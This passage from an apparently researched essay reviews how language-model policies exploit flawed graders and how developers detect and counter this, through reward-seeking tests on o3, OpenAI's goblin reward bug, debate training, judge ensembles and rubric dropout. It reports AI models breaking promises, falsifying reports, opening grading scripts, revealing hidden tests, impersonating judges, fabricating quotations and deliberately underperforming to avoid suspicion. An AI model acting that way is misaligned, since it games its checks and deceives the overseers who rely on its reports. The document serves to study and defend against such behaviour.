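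Such tests are unreliable because a model may recognise them. The full paper by the same researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes one model that saw a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Another, GPT‑5.5, treated a conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what the model believed before the test. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and manuals about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership each preferred, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. If $R$ is how often a copy does something, the measure is

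$$R(\text{grader for, leadership against}) - R(\text{grader against, leadership for}).$$

A positive result means the model tends to side with the grader. The conflict matters because a model that believes only that the grader likes something may infer that users and developers like it too.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. A late checkpoint of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time with those preferences reversed. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two checkpoints. A second test, which pressed the model to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

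The researchers also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training continued, while their choices between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one style comparison, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. Neither set of fictional documents mentioned the cheating, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than a few tricks. But when the researchers trained a model to favour users, the method still showed it leaning toward the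 grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but they have not confirmed it.

The evidence about o3 comes from one training run, and the fictional documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a low score on a new model would be hard to interpret. The results show that some checkpoints acted on their beliefs about the grader, but not that they would discover an unknown flaw in a judge by reasoning.

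Capable models do seem to look for such information. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints opened grading scripts or searched for details of the grader in up to a third of samples in some tests. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which GPT‑5.6 Sol put code into its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

This would weaken an audit based on exposure. A policy could have a near-zero propensity to write a bad answer in the auditor's sample, yet write it often once it inferred that the grader would reward it. A consistent grader may be easier to infer, because every trial gives the same result. Reading logs could also become harder if the policy tried to avoid suspicion. Anthropic reported that one of its models deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

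A patch might work unusually well on a reward-seeking policy while the policy believes the patched grader is scoring it. The late o3 checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. But Højmark and colleagues warn that training of this kind may teach a model only what each grader rewards. The patched error could then disappear from every training log and return in work the model believes nobody will grade. Retraining against the patched grader, the strictest test applied to the repairs so far, would not reveal that return. An auditor would also have to change what the policy believes about its grader and check whether the good behaviour continues.

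### The four tests

| Test | Patterns in Lyu and colleagues' runs | Biases planted in CHERRL | Reward-seeking in o3 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Yes, and usually with a correct prediction of which came first | Yes, from the logs of all six exploited runs, though sometimes with the wrong cause | Yes, by comparing copies with opposite beliefs |
| Reproduced | Yes, across several judges and versions of the policy | Yes, including with bonuses of different sizes | On two honesty tests, but in one training run |
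| Repaired | One pattern at a time, by a fixed rule | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Held under optimisation | The block held, but the policy exploited another pattern | Not tested | Not tested |

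## OpenAI's search for the source of the goblins

Unlike the researchers who planted biases in a judge, developers of a commercial product usually don't know what to look for or when it should appear. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures too often, and staff traced the habit to one of the rewards used in training. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins" and "Brutal little goblin of a dynamic".

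### A habit that no test measured

After GPT‑5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. "Goblin" was 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch than before, and "gremlin" was 52% more common. OpenAI says the habit may have started earlier.

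The company did not find these numbers especially alarming. After a 175% rise, a word that had appeared in one answer in 10,000 would still appear in fewer than three. No test score had fallen, and no training metric had jumped. A single goblin looked harmless, as did a single planted "feel free" ending, and the problem was how often they appeared. The word is easy to count, but nobody had a reason to count it until the researcher asked. OpenAI had no test for this problem, just as it had no test for sycophancy when it released the sycophantic update to GPT‑4o.

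Goblins became more common again with GPT‑5.4. In March 2026, a user called pants2 asked about them in a Hacker News post, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* One reply suggested that models tend to use phrases like "gremlins in the machine" because they express a complicated idea in a few words. If that were the main cause, goblins should have turned up wherever ChatGPT explained something complicated, but OpenAI's second investigation found that most of them came from one small group of answers.

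### From a personality to a reward

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added instructions to the system prompt. The instructions for "Nerdy" were to be a playful, wise mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT's answers but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. They averaged about 78 times as many mentions per answer as the other answers.

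The prompt explained some of this, but not why goblins had increased from one release to the next. OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to adopt personalities. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. For any one reward, the comparison amounts to

$$\text{uplift} = \bar{r}_{\text{with}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}},$$

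where $\bar{r}$ is the average score of each group. In an invented example, a reward gives an average of 0.8 to three answers with goblins and 0.7 to seven without, an uplift of 0.1. Comparing answers within a task matters because some tasks invite talk of creatures and may also earn higher or lower scores for other reasons.

The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out at once. Its uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the uplift, but at least 21 datasets are needed to produce that percentage, with 16 of them positive. If positive and negative uplift were equally likely, 16 or more of 21 datasets would be positive only about 1% of the time. A preference that leans the same way across most datasets gives auditors something stable to look for and correct.

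OpenAI could make this comparison because it had kept answers from training and could look at each reward separately. If it had kept only the total score, the Nerdy reward's preference would have been mixed with everything else that made an answer good or bad. It is unclear from the account whether staff read the original scores or ran the reward again. Stored scores from human raters would have allowed the same comparison, but only on answers the raters had already seen. Developers can also use a rerunnable reward to score old answers from any other dataset, and the discovery of the goblin problem won't affect its scores, as it might affect a human rater's.

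Rerunning the grader would also allow a stricter test. Answers with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful in other ways, which the Nerdy reward was supposed to favour. The résumé experiment avoided this problem by changing only the applicant's name. A developer could likewise replace "goblin" with "nuisance" in a few thousand answers and score both versions. OpenAI describes no such test, so the evidence that the word itself earned extra reward is good but not conclusive.

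OpenAI also does not state whether the grader that gave the reward was a reward model, a judge or something else. Mother Jones says human evaluators ranked the answers, which is common, but OpenAI's account does not confirm it. The repair would depend on the type of grader. If human raters liked goblins, a new reward model trained on their ratings would probably reward goblins too, but a judge might need only a change to its instructions. OpenAI found which reward favoured goblins but has not explained why it did, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues could explain why the hospital score was biased.

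### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet people who never chose that personality were also seeing goblins in their answers. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt had doubled from 2% of answers to 4%, mentions without it might have doubled from 0.05% to 0.1%. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from answers written with the prompt to answers written without it.

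Training data probably spread the goblin habit further. The reward made goblins more common in the answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning. OpenAI used such answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the examples it is given. A model trained on them then mentions goblins more readily, including in any answers it contributes to the next set of examples. When OpenAI searched GPT‑5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI reports no training run without these examples, so outsiders cannot tell how much they contributed to the habit.

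An experiment on small models suggests that such examples could matter a great deal. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that always mentioned goblins. When they trained a fresh model under the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed under that line, where goblins were 62 percentage points more common than under other prompts. The result changed if the model had first learned the habit with no system prompt. The table gives averages over three prompts used for the second round of training.

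| Training on goblin answers | Goblins under the second-round prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First round only, with no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second round only, under a particular prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both rounds | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The second round raised the rate of goblins under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0% in a model that had been through the first round, but hardly changed it in a fresh model. Zhao, Wu and colleagues think a language model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, so a habit spreads to other prompts only when training changes that persona. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four habits, a habit tended to spread more widely when the model internally represented the training prompts as more like its default (correlation 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other).

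This fits OpenAI's account of the loop. Once goblins were in the general fine-tuning data, a later reward for one personality could have increased them everywhere. But the models in the experiment were much smaller, and they learned the habit by imitation instead of reinforcement learning, from data with a goblin in every example. The experiment makes the loop more plausible but doesn't show that it happened at OpenAI.

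### Why GPT‑5.5 still mentioned goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. It also removed the goblin-favouring reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. Retiring the personality immediately reduced the number of goblins in GPT‑5.4's answers, as one would expect if two-thirds of them came from that personality. The other third came from ordinary answers, which the change did not affect.

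GPT‑5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT‑5.4 did, even excluding GPT‑5.4's Nerdy answers. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless clearly relevant. The line appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI had posted the prompt publicly with Codex's code, and people were already joking about it when the company published its explanation, as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) recounts.

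An instruction of this kind can hide a habit without removing it from the model's weights. OpenAI published a short command that lets users delete the instruction and "let the creatures run free". An instruction also doesn't always override training. In another experiment, Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted them every time. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced acceptance to 26.2%, while the model without this training accepted none under the same prompt.

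By March, the Nerdy reward had already altered the weights of released models, and the data for the next model included answers containing words it rewarded. Even if a repaired grader never makes the same error again, its old errors can still reach a new model through data collected before the repair, which seriously limits the premise that a fix stays fixed. A developer therefore has to record which datasets and models each grader influenced, and clean or retrain those too.

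Filtering the data works only on words that someone has thought to list. OpenAI had to look beyond goblins to find the trolls and pigeons, and removing every frog would have thrown away mostly good examples. A word filter would also miss whatever was behind one odd result from GPT‑5.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model to draw a unicorn out of text characters and got something that The Decoder thought looked much more like a goblin. (One drawing proves nothing, of course.)

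It is unknown whether the repairs worked in later models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a version of GPT‑5.5 remained in ChatGPT until newer models replaced it on 6 August 2026, about nine months after the first count of goblins. There appears to be no published count for GPT‑5.6 or any later model. OpenAI could find out by measuring the old tic words in each new model's answers, after removing any instruction against using them.

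### Finding a tic before anyone notices it

The goblin habit was easy to check for once someone suspected it, because a computer can count how often a word appears. Developers would rather find such habits before training, without having to guess the word. The log-reading detectors tested on planted biases are one option, but they work only after a habit has begun to spread.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for habits in the training data instead. A tool breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers group related features and list the groups that differ most between the answers raters preferred and those they rejected. A person then reads the list and decides which concepts the model should not learn.

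They tried this on Dolci, a public set of preference data, then trained a small Llama model on it to test the predictions. Predicted and actual changes matched closely across the whole dataset, with an $R^2$ of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. For habits tied to particular kinds of prompt, $R^2$ fell to 0.58, partly because some of these prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data. The weaker result is the relevant one for a personality that few people use. The audit also found that some of the preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, a more serious problem than goblins. As predicted, the trained model became less safe.

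In a separate test, Bhalla and colleagues planted a goblin habit by altering 5% of the training examples, after which about half of the model's answers to one set of test questions mentioned goblins. They then compared four ways of preventing this during training. The one closest to repairing a grader subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y).$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly answer $y$ to prompt $x$ shows the unwanted trait, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A second method adds a request for goblins to the training prompt, so that the model learns to associate them with the request and produces fewer when the request is removed. A third adjusts the model's internal activity during training, and a fourth leaves out the offending words. All four reduced the habit substantially, but leaving out words was less reliable for diffuse traits such as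 overconfidence, which no short list of words can capture. The developer must identify the trait before using any of these methods.

A safeguard that Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested has no such requirement. While a model trains under one prompt, the safeguard penalises it for changing how it answers with no system prompt. They trained a small model on programming problems with a grader that a fake test function could fool. Without the safeguard, the model cheated on 49.8% of new problems under the training prompt, and on 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. With the safeguard, cheating fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt they tried, and the model kept most of its improvement at programming. The grader was still just as easy to fool. The result is promising for errors that nobody has found, but it comes from three runs with one small model. A penalty on all change could also block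 improvements that a developer wants to spread.

### The four tests

| Test | The Nerdy reward | The models it influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Yes, but only about four months after the first count of goblins | Yes, after users complained and a researcher suggested the words |
| Reproduced | Yes, as higher scores for creature words in most datasets | Yes, in ChatGPT's answers and during training |
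| Repaired | OpenAI removed the reward instead of correcting it | An instruction restrained GPT‑5.5 in Codex, and no count is available for later models |
| Held under optimisation | Not tested, because OpenAI stopped using the reward | Unknown |

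## Debate training and other ways to change the target

OpenAI could stop using the reward that favoured goblins, but a developer training a model to write essays or give advice needs a grader. Patching the grader may not be enough, because the policy can start exploiting another flaw, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' runs. Developers can instead leave the flaws in place and make them harder to exploit. They can add an opponent that criticises the policy's answers, combine several judges, choose at random what to reward, or keep updating the grader during training.

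### A solver, a critic and a judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which researchers trained one language model to play two roles, solver and critic. The solver writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and the critic argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model, the judge, reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver and critic can reason privately before they write, and the judge doesn't see that reasoning.

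The judge gives eight separate verdicts. The solver's reward, $r$, is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is $1-r$, so if six verdicts favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Training improves the solver and critic together and leaves the judge unchanged.

In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training they keep only the solver's first answer. The critic is meant to make the reward more accurate, so they accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver learns to answer correctly.

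The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level and soon surpassed the judge. This setup imitates a likely future in which developers use an existing model to grade a more capable successor. The researchers knew the correct answers, but used them only to measure the results and to train one policy for comparison.

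### Training without a critic

Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that every policy they trained directly against the judge learned to exploit it. The reward kept rising, while accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. To track the judge's decline, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance:

$$\text{MCC} = (t - w)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

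Here $t$ is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, $w$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, $p$ is the share of all answers that are correct, and $q$ is the share of all answers the judge accepts. In an invented example, 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.63. Later, the policy has become more persuasive. 70 answers are still correct, but the judge now accepts 69 of them and 27 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96, while the MCC falls to 0.20.

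The policy used crude tricks, such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the data. The policy trained on true answers did much better on problems it had practised than on new ones. The policy trained against the judge had a smaller gap in reward between practised and new problems. The researchers suggest that a judge's errors are similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors on a few problems and do the same on many others.

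### What the critic added

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed steady for much longer. Accuracy peaked slightly higher, then levelled off near that peak instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. A developer without true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't know when to stop training.

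The comparison rests on few runs: three with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with true answers. Debate also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of its training data improved the solver. Slower learning may explain some of the delay in exploitation, though it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

The critic had to keep learning, because critics that stayed fixed did no better in preliminary experiments than having no critic. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge had to pick the better of two solutions than when it saw one solution at a time.

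The results support Brown-Cohen and Kenton's hypothesis that strong optimisation will find flaws in "any fixed provider of reward, no matter how intelligent", unless developers add something to prevent it. Their experiments involve only a few judges and one kind of task, so they can't establish this for every grader. No policy exploited the small judge xVerify in Lyu and colleagues' runs, for instance, but those runs were short and the policy was weak.

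### The critic's own tricks

Debate still uses a fixed judge, and the critic learned to exploit it too. In early experiments with no limit on the critic's visible output, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words by penalising longer ones.

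The critic's word limit is a patch for a known flaw, the judge's preference for long critiques, but it may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, the critic used bold text and capitals and described solutions as catastrophically flawed. In most runs, its instructions were to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge. But it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and by late in training it rarely conceded anything.

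Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic then made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level of debate with the ordinary judge, although the replies also contained capitals and accusations. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate improved on their baselines when the judge was above a certain ability level. A critic may therefore be least reliable as a safeguard for weak judges, which need the most help.

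Debate does not remove mistakes that the solver and critic share. Because they are the same model, the critic may miss the solver's honest mistakes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that two already badly misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. Mathematics is also a favourable test, since a specific mistake is easier to point out in a calculation than in advice or an essay.

An auditor can still rerun the frozen judge on any saved exchange. But an answer's grade now depends on the critique, and the critic changes throughout training. To find out what grade an answer would have received at step 500, the auditor has to generate several critiques with a copy of the critic from that step.

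### Several judges combined

Combining graders is an older idea. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 which found that averaging several reward models often reduces reward hacking but doesn't remove the errors they share. That work also found that ensembles help more when their members differ before they learn from preference data, which fits the later finding that reward models built on Llama and Gemma inherit different values. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tried to get the benefits of an ensemble with less computation, and got similar protection from one reward model with three separate outputs.

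A recent experiment with language-model judges was less encouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The reward depended on the probability that a judge would answer "Yes" when asked if the answer was correct. When the model served as its own judge, accuracy rose above 90% but later collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts then added Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models as judges and averaged the four scores. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model learned templates that most of the judges accepted.

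How much another judge adds depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 for nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, about 50 in 1,000, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of models and prompts were also worth about 2.6. Adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat better figure of 3.5 for ten judges, but again, changing the model family or the prompt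 did not eliminate shared errors.

These figures come from fixed sets of items. The damage is likely to be greater during training, because the policy can learn to produce answers on which the judges make the same mistakes.

Disagreement between the judges won't reveal those answers. Afrin and Shihab's analysis can be simplified by writing judge $j$'s score as $q + c + u_j$, where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the judges share and $u_j$ is that judge's own error. If the errors are independent of one another and equally variable across judges, the error in the average of $J$ judges has variance

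$$\text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Adding judges reduces the second term but not the first. If every judge scores confident answers one point too high, the scores are the same as if confident answers really were one point better, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. An auditor needs an outside measure, just as the hospital auditors needed laboratory results.

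Rentschler and Roberts again started with the policy as its own judge, but showed the judge the true answer for a small share of the problems. With true answers for 10% of problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. Adding three extra judges had not kept accuracy this stable. It isn't clear why the true answers helped so much, because a policy that tricked the judge on the other 99% of problems would still earn a high average reward. The researchers suggest that the true answers keep the judge's standard of correctness from drifting, which is plausible because training was changing the judge along with the policy.

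Combining frozen judges makes grades only slightly harder for an auditor to reproduce. The auditor needs a copy of every judge and its separate scores, because an average can hide which judge made a mistake. The main drawbacks are the extra computing and the risk that a provider withdraws one of the models.

### Judges and criteria drawn at random

A developer could also draw one judge at random for each question, so that the policy can't tailor its answer to the judge that will grade it. No published training run appears to test this. Simple arithmetic suggests that it would work much like averaging the judges' scores. Suppose one of three judges always accepts a certain bad answer and the other two never do. A random draw would accept that answer a third of the time, and averaging would give it a third of the full reward every time. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, the bad answer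 still gets more reward on average. With one flawed judge in ten, it would get only 10% of the full reward on average, less than honest attempts. If all the judges share the flaw, the bad answer gets full reward under either method.

The closest experiment randomly selected criteria rather than judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on science and medical questions, each with its own rubric. They observe that a criterion rewarded in the same way at every step is a stable target. For example, a model that opens every answer with a bulleted list may satisfy "well-organized" whatever the answer says. Their method ignores a random selection of the criteria at each training step. It ignores the same criteria for all answers to a question, so that their scores remain comparable.

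The training judge was GPT‑4o-mini. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much, scored the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the largest policy (8 billion weights) on research questions.

| Criteria ignored at each step | Peak score | Fall from the peak by step 600 | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
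| None | 67.5% | 21.5 points | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 69.4% | 18.0 points | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 69.8% | 16.4 points | 57.4% |

Ignoring criteria reduced the decline but didn't stop it. On medical questions, the same policy gained 2 points or less. These results are only estimates of quality, because the researchers ran each setting only once and the stronger judge is another language model. But the advantage persisted when they extended the runs to two full passes through the data.

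Why random selection helps is not obvious, since it doesn't change which answers come out ahead on average. Let $d_k$ be an answer's lead over the other answers on criterion $k$, including the criterion's weight. If each criterion has a chance $f$ of being ignored, the answer's total lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k d_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2.$$

Ignoring half the criteria at random shrinks every answer's mean score by the same factor, which GRPO's scaling cancels out, but the variance differs between answers. An answer that leads by 3 points on one criterion has a variance of 2.25, while one that leads by 1 point on each of three criteria has a variance of 0.75. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy only one criterion.

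Randomly ignoring criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria measure much the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one still rewards the trick. Ignoring similar criteria as a group gave better results at every model size. Drawing judges at random would probably have the same problem if some came from the same model family.

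Shared errors remain here too, because one judge graded all the criteria and random selection can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes such a case. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct.

### Graders updated during training

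A grader can change during training and still be easy to exploit. When Rentschler and Roberts used the policy as its own judge, the judge changed at every step, but nothing in the training corrected its mistakes. To make a grader harder to exploit, an update has to incorporate information about the policy's latest exploits.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this by using a second reward model as the ground truth. After each round of training, the researchers retrained the first reward model. Exploitation decreased each round, but the improvement began to level off after three, and some exploitation always remained. Restarting the policy from its original weights each time was the most robust approach, though it limited how much the policy could improve.

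Updates also need a reliable source of corrections. *Cooper* (2025) describes a method that trains the reward model alongside the policy, using simple rules that are seldom wrong when they mark an answer correct. No such rules exist for creative writing or counselling. For those tasks, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model periodically read the policy's recent answers and write penalties for recurring faults that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge then applied the penalties to every new answer.

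With the reward model alone, the policy's results on outside tests eventually declined. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and gave better results. The method still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, perhaps because the policy then found others. One language model detects the habits and another applies the penalties, so an error that both miss can survive. Auditors can read the written penalties, and a dated list of them would record what went wrong and when.

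Retraining a reward model leaves no such explanation, and the same answer may get different grades before and after. An auditor has to save each version and record which answers it graded. The final version may also work only for the policy it was trained alongside. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier work in which reward functions learned during one training run failed when used to train a new policy. The paper's own repaired reward functions did better in simulations of traffic, blood-sugar and pandemic control, but the blood-sugar one deteriorated when training ran much longer than the repair had.

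A developer can also overcorrect. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that a reward model trained to give the policy's answers lower scores may undervalue good ones, and that a changing reward makes it harder for training to settle.

### Unpredictable but reproducible

A grader can be unpredictable and still reproducible. Yang and colleagues' software calculates each random selection of criteria from the question's identifier and the training step number. An auditor who has the code and both values can recreate the selection exactly. The judge also grades every criterion in the same request, so the full results remain available. A random draw of judges could work the same way.

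This works as long as the policy can't make the same calculation. Some o3 checkpoints opened grading scripts, so a developer would be wise to keep the code and the numbers where the policy can't access them.

The greater loss with debate or an updated grader is that an auditor can't test every component before training starts, because the later critics and reward models don't exist yet. Such testing is possible with several frozen judges or a random choice of criteria. The auditor can still reproduce an old grade from saved copies, but has to repeat the search for errors as new versions appear. Those later versions will also face the most practised policy.

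### The four tests

| Test | Debate | Several judges | Random criteria | Updated graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Yes, by comparison with true answers | Yes, by comparison with true answers | Yes, by comparison with a stronger judge | Yes, in simulation and by reading recent answers |
| Reproduced | Only with saved copies of the critic | Yes, while every judge remains available | Yes, from the recorded numbers | Only with a saved copy of each version |
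| Repaired | The judge kept its flaws, and a word limit restrained the critic | No, the shared errors remained | No, the judge and its rubric kept their flaws | Partly, one round or penalty at a time |
| Held under optimisation | Yes, on mathematics and with short critiques | No, accuracy still collapsed | Partly, with a smaller decline | For longer, but some exploitation remained in simulation |
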